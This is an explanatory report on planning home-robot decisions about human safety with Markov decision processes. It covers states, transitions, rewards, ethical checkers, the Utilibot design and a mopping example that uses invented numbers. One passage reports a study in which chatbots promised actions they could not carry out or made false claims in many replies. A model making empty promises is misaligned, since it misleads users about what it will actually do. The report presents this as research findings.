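# Planning robot decisions about human safety with Markov decision processes

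## What a Markov decision process is and why robot safety needs one

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a series of decisions whose results depend partly on chance. The designer lists the situations that can arise, the actions available in each, the probability of each result, and a number for how good or bad each result is. An algorithm then works out the best action for each situation, considering both the immediate result and what is likely to follow. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, credit Richard Bellman with introducing the model in 1957, and researchers in operations research, control theory and economics have used it since. *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (2023) describes it as the foundational model for work on ethical decision making by machines.

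A home robot shows why later consequences matter. Suppose the robot mops the kitchen while the only person in the house is reading in another room. The mopping itself hurts nobody, but if she comes in for a glass of water before the floor dries, she may slip. By then the robot can do little more than call out a warning or stand in the doorway, and either is worse than having mopped after she went to bed.

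### The parts of the model

A *state* is a description of everything relevant to the decision at one moment. A state is usually written $s$, and the set of all states is written $S$. In the kitchen, one state could be "floor wet, person in the living room, robot by the sink". If the person moves to the doorway, the kitchen is in a different state.

An *action*, $a$, from a set $A$, is something the robot can do, such as mopping or asking the person where she is going. Waiting is also an action, since floors dry and people move while the robot stands still.

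The *transition probability* $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that action $a$, taken in state $s$, leads to state $s'$. If the robot mops while the person is reading, the floor will almost certainly be wet in the next state, and the person may have got up. The transition probability accounts for both changes, even though the robot doesn't cause her to get up. Boutilier and colleagues treat outside events the same way in their example of an office robot that fetches mail. New mail arrives with probability 0.2 at each step, whatever the robot does, and the transition probabilities for each of the robot's movements include that chance.

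The word "Markov" refers to an assumption about these probabilities, namely that the next state depends only on the present state and action:

$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \dots) = P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The Markov property is less restrictive than it looks. If the floor's slipperiness depends on how long ago the robot mopped, the designer can make "minutes since mopping" part of the state. Boutilier and colleagues point out that the property belongs to the model rather than the environment, so a designer can restore it by enlarging the state whenever the dependence reaches back a fixed number of steps, though this makes the model larger.

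A *reward*, $R(s, a)$, is the number the designer attaches to a state or a step. A clean floor might earn a small positive number and a fall a large negative one. (So the name is a bit misleading: many of the rewards that matter for safety are penalties.)

A *policy*, or plan in everyday language, is a rule that gives an action for every state, $\pi(s) = a$. Some policies give a probability for each action instead, $\pi(a \mid s)$. "Mop if she is asleep, otherwise wait" is a policy for a very small model of the kitchen. A full policy also covers unwanted states, such as a wet floor with the person already walking towards it.

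The *value* of a state is the expected sum of rewards from that state onward under a given policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s, \pi\right]$$

When the floor is wet, a state in which the person is leaving the house has a higher value than one in which she is coming in, though the immediate reward may be the same in both.

The symbol $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step it lies in the future. In one run of the office example, the robot earns 10 at the start and another 10 five steps later. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the later reward counts as $10 \times 0.9^5$, or about 5.9. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the process has no fixed end, but Boutilier and colleagues warn designers to check that it is appropriate. A common justification is that money earned sooner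 can earn interest, which seems hard to apply to injuries. A hip broken this evening is as serious as one broken this morning, but a low discount factor gives the later injury less weight.

### Why the best next action can be the wrong one

A little algebra shows what goes wrong when a robot looks only at the immediate reward. Let mopping earn a reward $r$ at once, and let a fall, if there is one, cost $h$ one step after the mopping. Write $p$ for the chance of a fall if the robot mops now, and $q$ for the smaller chance if it waits one step and then mops. Mopping now is worth $r - \gamma p h$. Waiting first is worth $\gamma r - \gamma^2 q h$. Waiting is therefore the better choice whenever

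$$\gamma h\,(p - \gamma q) > (1 - \gamma)\, r$$

The left side is the harm that waiting avoids, and the right side is the value lost by getting the clean floor later. A robot that considers only immediate reward compares $r$ for mopping with 0 for waiting, and mops every time. Its choice doesn't depend on $p$, $q$ or $h$, so making the penalty for a fall a thousand times larger would not change its behavior.

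One could address this by penalizing the robot directly for wet floors. Somebody would then have to do the calculation an MDP performs, working out the right penalty based on who is likely to walk through the kitchen and when.

Machine ethics is the field that tries to build moral considerations into software. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) write in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* that most existing systems in the field are short-sighted in this way, greedily selecting the action that looks best immediately when they should take future decisions into account.

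### Planners and checkers

Many designers of ethical robots have instead added a checker, a module that examines an action the robot is about to take and permits or vetoes it. The best-known example is the *ethical governor* that Ronald Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech designed for autonomous weapons. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), the governor intercepts commands from the robot's main decision system. When a command involves lethal force, the governor puts the evidence about the situation in logical form and tests the command against prohibitions and obligations drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It vetoes any command that violates a prohibition or leaves an obligation unmet. Arkin later adapted the design to health care, where it monitors the interaction between a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver,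 and he told Robohub that he believed it could work for service robots too.

Alan Winfield's group in Bristol gave a small mobile robot a checker called a "consequence engine", which simulates the robot and its surroundings (Winfield, Blum and Liu, *Towards an Ethical Robot*, 2014). Every half second, the engine simulates about 30 possible next actions for ten simulated seconds each and scores the danger to the robot and to anyone nearby. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action least dangerous to the human, even if that means bumping into them. In Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014), Winfield compares the engine to a governor because it inhibits bad actions and lets the robot's ordinary controller choose among the rest.

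The group tested the consequence engine with a second robot playing the human, which drove straight at a virtual hole it could not sense. The robot with the consequence engine diverted it in every run. They then sent two stand-in humans towards the hole at about the same time. Over 33 runs, the robot saved one 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, although there was time to save one. Winfield, in Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), blames the 14 failures on dithering. The robot set off towards one stand-in, detected the danger to the other, turned round and ran out of time.

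Each of those turns satisfied the rule, but together they saved nobody. The engine started afresh every half second and scored each candidate action without accounting for the robot's later choices. In an MDP, a step towards one of the stand-ins leads to a state in which that one is easier to save, so the value of continuing towards it rises. A planner should therefore switch targets less often. This is an inference from how values work, since Winfield and colleagues did not run a planner for comparison.

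Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, then checked the engine using model checking, an exhaustive search through a formal model of a program. They proved that if the engine selects an action after which it predicts that the human will fall into the hole, it predicts the same fall for every other action. This is a useful guarantee about the options available at that moment, but it does not cover how the robot came to have only bad options, which is the source of the harm in the kitchen. A ten-second simulation started while the kitchen is empty will not predict any harm from mopping.

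Researchers are still proposing one-action checkers. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, compute a risk score from a written description of a robot arm's task. The arm carries out the task if the score is below a threshold and moves to a safe pose if it is above. The evidence for the design is weak. The tests took place in simulation, and the language model behind the score classified only 72 to 73% of its validation examples correctly, missing 419 of 1,285 ethically sensitive ones. Better accuracy would not solve the kitchen problem, because the words "mop the kitchen floor" contain no information about where the person will be while the floor dries. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026), which proposes scoring a robot's whole course of behaviour, criticises governors and consequence engines in general for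 judging individual actions or short plans.

There is still a good case for a checker. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) argue in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* that a separate ethical layer works as a fail-safe just before the robot acts, and that engineers can inspect and verify it without analysing the rest of the controller. A planner alone has no such safeguard, so an error in its probabilities or rewards directly affects the robot's behaviour. A designer can use both, with an MDP to choose the course of action and a checker to catch the worst errors.

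### The Utilibot proposal

The idea of using an MDP to protect people in the home goes back at least to *The Utilibot Project* (Cloos, 2005). Christopher Cloos was reacting to home robots such as the Care-O-bot, an assistant for elderly and disabled people. Its designers relied on duplicate sensors, an analysis of possible system failures and limits on the robot's movements to keep people safe. Cloos thought of this as "hard coding" safety and doubted that it would last as robots became more autonomous. He wanted a robot that could work out the safest course of action for the person during any task.

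One of his examples is mopping, because a wet floor can cause a fall. Falls, poisoning and fires or burns are the three leading forms of fatal accidental injury in the home, according to the statistics he cites. The Utilibot would learn when its user tends to walk through the kitchen, check her calendar and, if still unsure, ask whether she expects to go in there within the next twenty minutes. Winfield's engine simulates only ten seconds.

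In the design, several networks estimate the state of the person and the house, and an MDP then "decomposes the planning problem" to find the course of action that maximises human safety and well-being. Cloos explains that the networks alone are not enough because they can find the best answer to a one-off decision but fall short when the best result depends on a sequence of decisions. He offers only a sketch and reports no working robot or trial, so the paper doesn't show that the design works. He suggests starting tests in a laboratory full of sensors, with a single user.

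### What makes an action right, and how to choose one

The Utilibot takes its name from utilitarianism, the theory that an action is right if and only if it produces at least as much total well-being as any alternative. In deontology, whether an action is right depends on whether it respects duties, such as the duty not to deceive people, even when breaking the duty would do more good overall. Virtue ethics focuses on character and on what an honest or caring person would do in the circumstances. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, found no consensus among builders of machine ethics systems on which theory suits any particular domain.

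Utilitarianism and MDPs both involve adding up numbers and seeking the largest total, so people often confuse two claims. The first is a *criterion of rightness*, which says that maximising well-being is what makes an action right. The second is about a *decision procedure*, and says that maximising expected reward is a good way to decide what to do. Someone can accept either claim and reject the other. A utilitarian might think that robots will do more good by following a few simple rules than by calculating. A deontologist might be happy for a robot to plan with an MDP, as long as the plan never breaches a duty.

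Cloos uses the distinction to answer two objections to building a utilitarian machine. The first is that utilitarianism tells an agent to do what will actually have the best consequences, which only an omniscient agent could know in advance. The second is that no machine could calculate all the consequences of all its actions for everyone affected, for all time. Cloos replies that both objections mistake a criterion for a procedure. Most utilitarians use the principle of utility to say what would make an action right, and do not require anyone to establish before acting that the action will meet that standard. A robot's designer can therefore keep utilitarianism as the standard and let the robot decide by a separate method. The method Cloos proposes is to choose the action with the highest expected utility given what the robot has observed.

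This seems right as a reply to the demand for omniscience. If the robot mops the kitchen floor after the person says she isn't going there, and she then changes her mind and slips, the decision to mop was not a bad one even though it turned out badly.

The reply is weaker against the objection about computation, because the procedure also has to run on a real machine. Cloos concedes that accounting for every combination of health variables would be impossible, and he limits the first Utilibot to one user and three household tasks. The robot therefore maximises an estimate of one person's physical health rather than the total well-being of everyone affected. A procedure can fall short of its criterion, but somebody has to show that it comes close enough, for example that a robot planning in this way injures fewer people than one with a fixed rule against mopping while anyone is at home. Cloos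 does not try to show this. His stated reason for choosing decision theory is convenience, in that it "lends itself to machine implementation".

The distinction also leaves open whether utilitarianism is the right criterion. Kolker and colleagues object that using it as the only basis for decisions assumes that each outcome can be represented by a single number, though there is no clear or agreed method for assigning the numbers. Faster computers and better probabilities would not remove that objection. A comment quoted in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* takes the more cautious position that, if consequences matter morally at all, the builder of a robot that weighs them can say that it attends to one kind of moral consideration, without claiming that it chooses the right action all things considered. The builder of the mopping robot could say this about slips, but would need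 a separate argument that it is acceptable to trade a risk of injury against a clean floor at all.

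## Modelling the home, the person and the chances of harm

A planner can weigh the risk of someone slipping against the benefit of a clean floor only if the model includes slipping. The designer decides what to include when choosing the states, the actions, the length of a time step and the transition probabilities. The planner then finds the best policy for that model. If the model omits a danger, the policy can be optimal for the model and still get someone hurt. Designers do much of this modelling by instinct, according to *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, and some papers state their variables without justifying them, which makes a missing variable hard to spot.

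### Choosing the states, actions and time step

Acting ethically can require a model to include details that the task does not, as *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* points out. Mopping needs only two states, "floor dirty" and "floor clean". But a robot with only these two states has to treat an empty house like one where someone is walking towards the kitchen, because both are the same state in its model. To account for that person's safety, the model also needs to include whether the floor is wet and where the person is.

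Other details are harder to guess from a job description. For *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), researchers asked residents, caregivers and other groups about a robot that would guide people to a therapy room. Every group worried that residents might fall on the way, and the study adds that a fright could also endanger them. A designer thinking only about the route would model the corridor and the robot's position, but might well leave out how steady the resident is on her feet or whether she has noticed the robot behind her.

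Each extra detail in the model multiplies the number of states. Boutilier and colleagues model an office robot using five possible locations, five levels of tidiness in the lab and four yes-or-no facts about mail and coffee, which makes $5 \times 5 \times 2^4 = 400$ states. One more yes-or-no fact would double that to 800. Designers therefore have to leave details out, and those that matter only for safety are easy to drop because the robot does its job just as well without them.

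A model can also lead to bad decisions if it leaves out a possible action. *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* gives the example of a power company whose model allows only a high and a low price, so customers pay the high price even when a normal one would have been best. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) simulated a cleaning robot that finds broken glass. The glass will injure a person who walks in, and vacuuming it up will damage the robot. When the robot had no way to warn the person, it vacuumed up the glass despite the damage. In a similar scenario with a "warn" action, it interrupted the person's phone call to warn them and left the glass on the floor.

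Designers can easily forget to include asking a question as another action, because it doesn't do any cleaning. Current systems also seem to ask questions unevenly. *HomeLoop* (2026), a simulated benchmark of 20 household tasks, reports a large gap between six models in how they gathered evidence before acting on ambiguous alerts. The best model scored 61.9% overall.

The model needs transition probabilities for waiting, because the home can change and the person can get hurt while the robot does nothing. In Kasenberg and Scheutz's simulation, a puddle of water evaporates if the robot leaves it alone, but the glass stays. The person has a 0.125 chance of changing rooms at each step, so if the robot waits beside the glass for one step, the chance of an injury is also 0.125.

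That number also depends on the length of a step. Over ten steps, the chance that the person changes rooms at least once is

$$1 - (1 - 0.125)^{10} \approx 0.74$$

If the designer lengthens each step from one minute to ten to make the model smaller but leaves the 0.125 in the table unchanged, the model will badly underestimate how often the person walks into danger.

Long steps also hide the order in which things happen. Boutilier and colleagues consider a step in which mail arrives and the robot also picks up the mail. The robot gets the new letter only if it arrived before the pickup. In the kitchen, the person may cross the floor before or after the robot wets it, and if both happen within one step, the transition probability has to average over the two orders. Worse, if one step covers the whole job of mopping, the robot can't stop partway through to call for help.

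Even accurate probabilities can build an existing harm into a plan. *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* describes a network that cuts power to a neighbourhood partly because shortages are more likely there, a result of years of neglected infrastructure. Similarly, if ambulances are slow to reach a poor district, calling one saves fewer lives there, and a home robot's planner could assign less value to calling one for the people who live there.

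### How the Utilibot turns risk factors into transitions

The Utilibot design shows where transition probabilities might come from in a real house. Cloos divides its decision system into four modules, the first two of which are Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects, and each variable has a table giving its probability for every combination of its causes.

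The *User Network* models the person's health. For strokes, one table would contain $P(\text{Stroke} \mid \text{Hypertension})$, the probability of a stroke given high blood pressure. The network also repeats its variables at successive moments, so the robot can use readings from a wearable sensor to update its estimate of the person's present health and predict the next change. For example, the robot could estimate how likely a stroke is for someone who has had one before, has high blood pressure but no diabetes, feels numb, and shows a certain pattern on a heart monitor.

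The *Environment Network* does the same for the house. It contains probabilities such as $P(\text{Fall} \mid \text{WetFloor})$ and a map of hazards. The robot can use the map to look up the chance of a fall when the kitchen floor is wet.

The *Decision Network* combines the two with the actions the robot could take and how useful their results would be. Each action has conditions and effects; heating water for tea, for instance, requires water and a hot stove. The fourth module, the *planner*, treats the combined network as an MDP and computes a policy.

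The probabilities in the first two modules are not yet transition probabilities. $P(\text{Fall} \mid \text{WetFloor})$ contains no action, and it doesn't include the chance that anyone will walk in. Cloos does not write out the missing calculation, but for a robot that mops a dirty floor it would look something like this:

$$P(\text{fallen} \mid \text{dirty}, \text{mop}) = P(\text{wet} \mid \text{mop}) \times P(\text{enters} \mid \text{wet}) \times P(\text{falls} \mid \text{enters}, \text{wet})$$

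The Environment Network supplies the last factor. The middle factor comes from the person's habits, her calendar and her answer if the robot asks. Writing the factors separately also shows what each precaution does. Asking lowers the chance that she enters, while a quick-drying cleaning fluid would shorten the time during which entering is dangerous.

The stroke case needs one more distinction. The answer to the robot's question about numbness and blood pressure is an estimate of the *present* state, since the person is either having a stroke or not. A transition probability says what happens next under each action. From "stroke, nobody called", contacting the emergency services leads with high probability to "stroke, ambulance on its way", whereas carrying on with the mopping leads to "stroke, still untreated", with a growing chance of death or lasting damage. (The planner here takes the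 present state as known, which is why Cloos wants to begin in a laboratory full of sensors.)

The Utilibot's emergency response to stroke also shows how a state can be too coarse. Cloos proposes giving aspirin to a person with a suspected stroke, and describes this and the other first-aid actions as non-threatening. But aspirin can worsen strokes caused by bleeding in the brain, and distinguishing these from other strokes requires a brain scan. A model with a single "stroke" state can't represent that difference, so its planner would use only the average effect of the pill.

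### Promises, refusals and earlier warnings

Because of the Markov property, the past can affect a plan only through the present state. So if something in the past matters morally, the designer has to include it in the state.

Suppose the robot tells the person at breakfast that it won't mop until she has gone to bed. At eight in the evening, the kitchen floor is dirty and she is in the living room. If the state contains only those two facts, the robot will do whatever it would have done without the promise, because the state has no variable for the promise.

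Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, studied the same gap in chatbots. A chatbot that replies "I will remind you tomorrow", but cannot run again until the user writes, has promised something it cannot do. In tests with 293 requests, four small open-weight models with no tools made such promises or false claims in 45.9% of their responses. A frontier model did so in 4.4%, although it judged its own replies. When the system can keep a promise, Tang and colleagues require the agent to back it with an action in the same turn, for example by writing to a memory or setting a reminder. The robot's equivalent is a variable, "promised not to mop before bedtime", that changes when the robot makes the promise.

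A stored fact about the past can affect the robot's plan in two ways. It can change the transition probabilities. In the broken-glass simulation, a person who has heard the warning can enter the room without injury, so the state should include whether the person has been warned. A stored fact can also change whether an action wrongs someone. If the robot has promised not to mop, mopping wrongs the person, even if the floor gets just as wet as it would have without the promise. Only the reward, or a constraint on the policy, can reflect that wrong.

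*Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) uses a care robot as an example of rewards that depend on history. The robot should make sure that a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours, so the reward for his taking a pill now depends on what he took earlier. The standard remedy is to build a larger MDP whose states include enough history to determine the reward. If only the first achievement of a goal is rewarded, one extra bit recording whether it has already happened is enough. The pill example needs something like a clock showing the hours since the last dose.

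Each possible sequence of states in the original problem matches exactly one sequence in the larger MDP, with the same probability and the same rewards, so the best policy for the larger MDP is also the best history-dependent policy for the original problem.

Deciding what to store in the model takes some moral judgement. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) simulates a robot that reminds a resident to take medicine and uses timers to track the cycle. When the robot detects that the resident has not taken it, one option is to report this to a care worker at once. "Reminded, not taken" is a sensible state for managing medicines, but it fits both a resident who forgot and one who refused. If the robot should treat refusing differently from forgetting, the designer has to record refusal separately.

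The model may also need to store more about consent than a bare "yes". In a worked example from *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a patient agrees that a robot nurse may help with "daily care". The nurse passes the medicine round to a pharmacy robot, which passes it to a bedside robot. When the bedside robot is ready to give the medicine three hours later, it has no record of the patient's original preferences or of the conversation. The proposed system then asks the patient again. If the state recorded what the patient agreed to and when, a planner could at least account for the possibility that "daily care" might not cover medicine given by a different robot three hours later.

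Promises also have to allow for chance, because the robot cannot guarantee that the floor will be dry by nine. *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making* (2017) treats a commitment as a minimum probability of reaching a given state by a given time. The agent must meet that minimum even if it does not know which of several MDPs describes its surroundings. This definition gives meaning to a promise that the floor will "almost certainly" be dry by nine. It also requires the state to include the time.

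All this makes the model grow quickly. Adding a yes-or-no record of one promise, one refusal and one warning to the 400-state office robot model gives it 3,200 states, and adding a pill clock with nine settings brings the total to 28,800. Kasenberg and Scheutz automate the record-keeping by attaching a small automaton to each norm, such as a rule against talking to people until they have finished speaking. The automaton tracks how far events have satisfied or broken the norm. Each combined state includes the state of the home and the state of every automaton, so the number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of norms. They concede that the method quickly becomes unworkable even for moderately sized sets of norms.

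A good summary of the past can be much smaller than the full history. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) considers sharing 24 doughnuts among three children, one at a time. There are $3^{24}$ possible orders, about 282 billion, but to check for equal shares the robot only needs to remember how many doughnuts each child has had so far, and there are only 2,925 possible combinations of those counts. Checking the counts only at the end can miss unfairness along the way. If two countries each receive 40,000 doses of a vaccine, but one gets all of its doses before the other gets any, the totals are equal even though the second country has spent months without protection.

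Thiébaux and colleagues also reduce the computation by building the larger MDP as the planner explores it, so combinations the planner never needs to consider take up no memory, but someone still has to decide that the refusal is worth recording.

### Where the probabilities of injury come from

Cloos would take the Utilibot's first probabilities from experts, case studies and statistical reports, which usually group people by age, race and sex. The user would then fill in a detailed medical questionnaire, and the robot would briefly monitor her vital signs to establish a baseline. These steps would adjust the group's probabilities to fit her.

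The adjustment can be large. Cloos cites figures that high blood pressure makes a stroke four times as likely. Let $r$ be the risk for someone with normal blood pressure, and suppose, for illustration, that a third of the people in her age group have high blood pressure. The average risk in the group is then

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\, r + \tfrac{1}{3}\,(4r) = 2r$$

Nobody in the group has the average risk of $2r$. A robot that used this average would overestimate the risk by a factor of two for most people and underestimate it by the same factor for those in the most danger. It might ask most people too many questions and react too slowly when someone at high risk has a numb arm.

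Personal details don't remove the problem completely. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, raises the risk of stroke about fivefold. Multiplying the two figures to give a person with both conditions a risk of $20r$ is right only if each condition multiplies the risk by the same amount whether or not the other is present, and neither figure is evidence that it does.

Medical statistics also need converting, because a transition probability is the chance of something happening in one step, while health risks usually cover a year or more. If the yearly chance of a stroke is $p$ and a year has $n$ steps, a constant chance per step would be $1 - (1-p)^{1/n}$. With a yearly risk of 1% and steps of twenty minutes, that is roughly 4 in 10 million. The real chance will be higher at some times than others, and a designer who spreads it evenly loses the warning signs that the User Network is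 meant to detect.

The probability of a fall is even harder to estimate. Cloos cites 12 million nonfatal accidental injuries in the home each year, but a count of injuries cannot give $P(\text{Fall} \mid \text{WetFloor})$, because it leaves out everyone who crossed a wet floor safely. An expert could estimate this probability, or a researcher could film kitchens to measure it.

The robot cannot easily learn the figure from one household either. If the chance of a fall is 0.002 each time it mops, it should expect one fall in 500 moppings, which takes almost ten years at one mopping a week. Waiting for falls would also mean letting her fall in order to collect data. Learning the factors separately is more practical. The robot can observe within weeks, at no risk to her, how often she walks into the kitchen in the evening. It has to estimate her chance of slipping once she is there from data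 on other people and from what it knows about her balance, eyesight and shoes.

### The mopping robot as an MDP

The rest of this report uses an invented example with invented probabilities. A robot is about to mop the kitchen floor of a house where one person lives. The model has six states. It starts in "dirty floor", may pass through "fallen", and finishes in one of four end states: "clean", "left dirty", "recovered" or "dead".

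| State | Action | Next state and probability |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty floor | Mop now | Fallen 0.02, clean 0.98 |
| Dirty floor | Ask whether anyone will come through, then mop | Fallen 0.002, clean 0.998 |
| Dirty floor | Leave the floor | Left dirty 1 |
| Fallen | Call for help at once | Recovered 0.95, dead 0.05 |
| Fallen | Finish mopping, then call | Recovered 0.80, dead 0.20 |

We could get 0.02 by assuming that mopping always wets the floor, that the person has a 1 in 5 chance of coming in before it dries, and that she has a 1 in 10 chance of falling if she does. Asking first might cut the chance that she comes in to 1 in 50, which gives 0.002. Some risk of a fall remains because she can change her mind.

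The chance that she dies is the chance that she falls multiplied by the chance that the fall is fatal. If the robot mops now and calls at once when she falls, the chance of death is $0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.001$, or one in a thousand. If it finishes the floor before calling, the chance is four in a thousand. Asking first and calling at once lowers the chance to one in ten thousand.

The model is small enough to work through by hand because it leaves out a lot. It gives "Leave the floor" no chance of a fall, although a dirty kitchen floor may be greasy, so it may make doing nothing look safer than it is. It treats asking and mopping as a single action, whereas a fuller model would have a separate state for "she says she is coming", in which the robot could decide to wait. It also assumes that the robot notices every fall immediately, and none of its six states could record a promise the robot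 made at breakfast not to mop before bedtime.

The states also leave out whether the floor is clean. "Recovered" covers both a person who recovers while the floor is half-mopped and one who recovers after the robot has finished mopping. If the designer wants to give credit for finishing, the reward has to depend on the action the robot took in "fallen".

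## Putting human well-being on a reward scale

The mopping robot's transition probabilities give the chance that someone falls, and the chance that she then dies. To choose an action, the planner also needs a number for how bad each outcome is. *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* points out that a reward function converts all good and bad outcomes into the same unit, whoever they affect and however people would normally measure them. There is no agreed way to do this, but the designer has to choose numbers. A bad choice can get someone hurt even if every probability in the model is accurate.

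### What counts as well-being

Cloos takes a *eudaimonic* approach (from the Greek for flourishing), which defines a person's well-being as the degree to which she is fully functioning. He links functioning to life, health and safety, so the first Utilibot considers only the user's physical health. A second version would measure pleasure and pain, using a questionnaire about how healthy the user feels. A third would aim at something like happiness, and would include a second person in its calculations because much of our happiness depends on other people.

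By choosing what to reward, the designer takes a side in a dispute about what well-being is, and that choice can change what the robot should do. Suppose the resident loves cooking, but her hands shake and she sometimes burns herself. A robot that considers only her physical health has a reason to take over at the stove, while one that also considers her pleasure has a reason to let her cook. Some philosophers think well-being is getting what one wants. On that view, her wish to cook for herself would matter even on days when she doesn't enjoy it.

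The designer also has to decide whose well-being to include. The first Utilibot monitors only its user, so a neighbour's fall on a wet floor doesn't affect its reward. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) list the people with an interest in how a driverless car behaves, including passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and nearby residents, and note that the weight each group deserves may vary by vehicle and region. They advise designers to look for missing outcomes, because outcomes left out of the reward don't affect the planner's choices.

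### Measuring health by vital signs

Cloos's scale runs from -1000 for death to +1000 for optimal vital signs. A body temperature of 108°F or more scores -1000 because it is fatal, and he suggests -800 for 104°F, a high fever. He claims that the scale is not arbitrary because vital sign values are specific to the species. Optimal human blood pressure, for example, is 120/80.

This is a good argument for where to put the top of the scale, and perhaps the bottom. It doesn't settle how bad anything in between is. Suppose normal temperature is 98.6°F, and draw a straight line from +1000 there to -1000 at 108°F. A temperature of 104°F then scores

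$$1000 - 2000 \times \frac{104 - 98.6}{108 - 98.6} \approx -149$$

Cloos's -800 is far lower. It implies that going from a normal temperature to 104°F loses 1,800 of the scale's 2,000 points, which leaves only 200 between a high fever and death. Both curves use the same healthy and fatal temperatures. A designer could replace the curves with data on how often people die at each temperature, but those data would measure how dangerous a fever is, not how bad it is to have one and survive.

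Vital signs also miss some harms. A woman with a broken wrist may have normal blood pressure an hour later and still be unable to dress herself. Knox and colleagues describe a passenger whose driver brakes later than she would like. For a moment she doesn't know whether he has seen the car in front, so the ride is unpleasant even though she is never in danger. They consider asking passengers to rate their trips, but worry that people report their own experiences unreliably and that constant surveys would be a nuisance. They suggest observing whether passengers use the service again. That wouldn't work well for a home robot whose user depends on it and can't easily switch.

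A designer also has to decide whether a score applies to one time step or to a whole outcome. Cloos distinguishes a state's *reward*, its short-term value, from its *utility*, which includes the value of the states likely to follow. His -800 is a utility, so it should already cover the rest of the illness. If a designer enters it as a reward for every step the fever lasts, a two-step fever scores -1600, and the planner will treat it as worse than death.

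Combinations of symptoms are even harder to score. Ten vital signs at five levels each have $5^{10}$ combinations, nearly 10 million, which is too many to score one by one. Cloos instead uses a *multiattribute utility function*, which scores an outcome by its attributes. If the scores for the ten signs can be added, the designer needs only 50 numbers, one for each level of each sign. Cloos applies the idea to a repeated stroke, treating the damage as cumulative.

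When scores are added, two harms worth -600 each total -1200, which is again worse than death. A sum can also count the same harm more than once. A heart attack changes the heart's electrical signal, raises blood pressure and speeds up the pulse, so a separate penalty for each sign would penalise one heart attack three times. Cloos avoids this by scoring such groups of signs together. Knox and colleagues recommend checking any reward function for overlapping terms, such as a penalty for collisions and another for repair costs.

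### Scales from health economics

Health economists compare non-fatal conditions with death, usually in *quality-adjusted life years* (QALYs). A year in full health counts as 1 and being dead counts as 0. A year in poor health falls in between, or below 0 if people consider the condition worse than being dead. If a year with an illness counts as 0.6, ten years with it are worth six QALYs.

One way to find the weight is the *standard gamble*. An interviewer asks people to choose between living with the illness and a treatment that restores full health with probability $p$ but otherwise kills them. The interviewer varies $p$ until they have no preference, and that value of $p$ is the weight. Another way is the *time trade-off*, in which the interviewer asks how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with the illness. Someone who answers "six" gives the illness a weight of 0.6.

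We can apply the standard gamble to Cloos's fever by finding the $p$ at which the treatment is worth the same as leaving the fever alone:

$$-800 = 1000p - 1000(1 - p)$$

This gives $p = 0.1$. A planner using Cloos's numbers would therefore choose a treatment that cured the fever 11% of the time and killed the patient 89% of the time. With the straight-line score of -149, the planner would still accept a 57% chance of killing her. Hardly anyone with a fever would agree to either treatment, so both scores are wrong by a large margin.

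QALYs have problems too. The standard gamble and the time trade-off often give different weights for the same condition, partly because people differ in how they feel about risk. The weights also depend on who is asked, because people who have lived with a disability for years often rate their lives higher than healthy people expect. The public's answers can therefore make a disabled life look worse than it is to the person living it.

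A more serious objection is that QALYs can make it less valuable to save a disabled person's life. If two people each have ten years left, and one has a condition with a weight of 0.6, saving the healthy person gains ten QALYs and saving the other gains six. If they were a married couple and both needed help, a home robot that maximised QALYs would go to the healthy one first. The designer could give every life saved the same value, but then the reward would no longer measure QALYs.

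Governments often use a different scale, the *value of a statistical life*, to weigh a project's cost against the reduction in risk of death. According to Knox and colleagues, the US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.6 million in 2020. Economists estimate this value from what people will pay for slightly more safety, or from the extra wages they demand for dangerous work. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,160 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $11.6 million to prevent one expected death.

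Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every part of a driving reward in money, so that the designer doesn't need to invent weights. They found that some outcomes were fairly straightforward to price. But what people will pay for safety depends on what they can afford, so a robot that used each household's own figure would protect rich people more. Using an average figure for everyone avoids this, but that figure applies only to small risks spread over many people and isn't the price at which someone would agree to die.

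Neither scale has an obvious place for dignity or autonomy. A robot that locked the resident out of the kitchen until the floor was dry would prevent every slip without harming her health, but she might still be furious, with good reason. The designer could add a penalty for overriding her wishes, but would then have to decide how large it should be relative to the reward for a clean floor.

### The mopping robot's rewards

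The mopping example uses the following invented rewards.

| Outcome or action | Reward |
|---|---|
| Floor clean, nobody hurt | +10 |
| Asking whether anyone will come through | -2 |
| Floor left dirty | 0 |
| Person falls and recovers | -200 |
| Person falls and dies | -1000 |
| Finishing the mopping after a fall | +10 |

The sizes of these numbers mean nothing individually. If we multiplied all of them by 50, the robot would behave in exactly the same way. What matters is the exchange rate between them:

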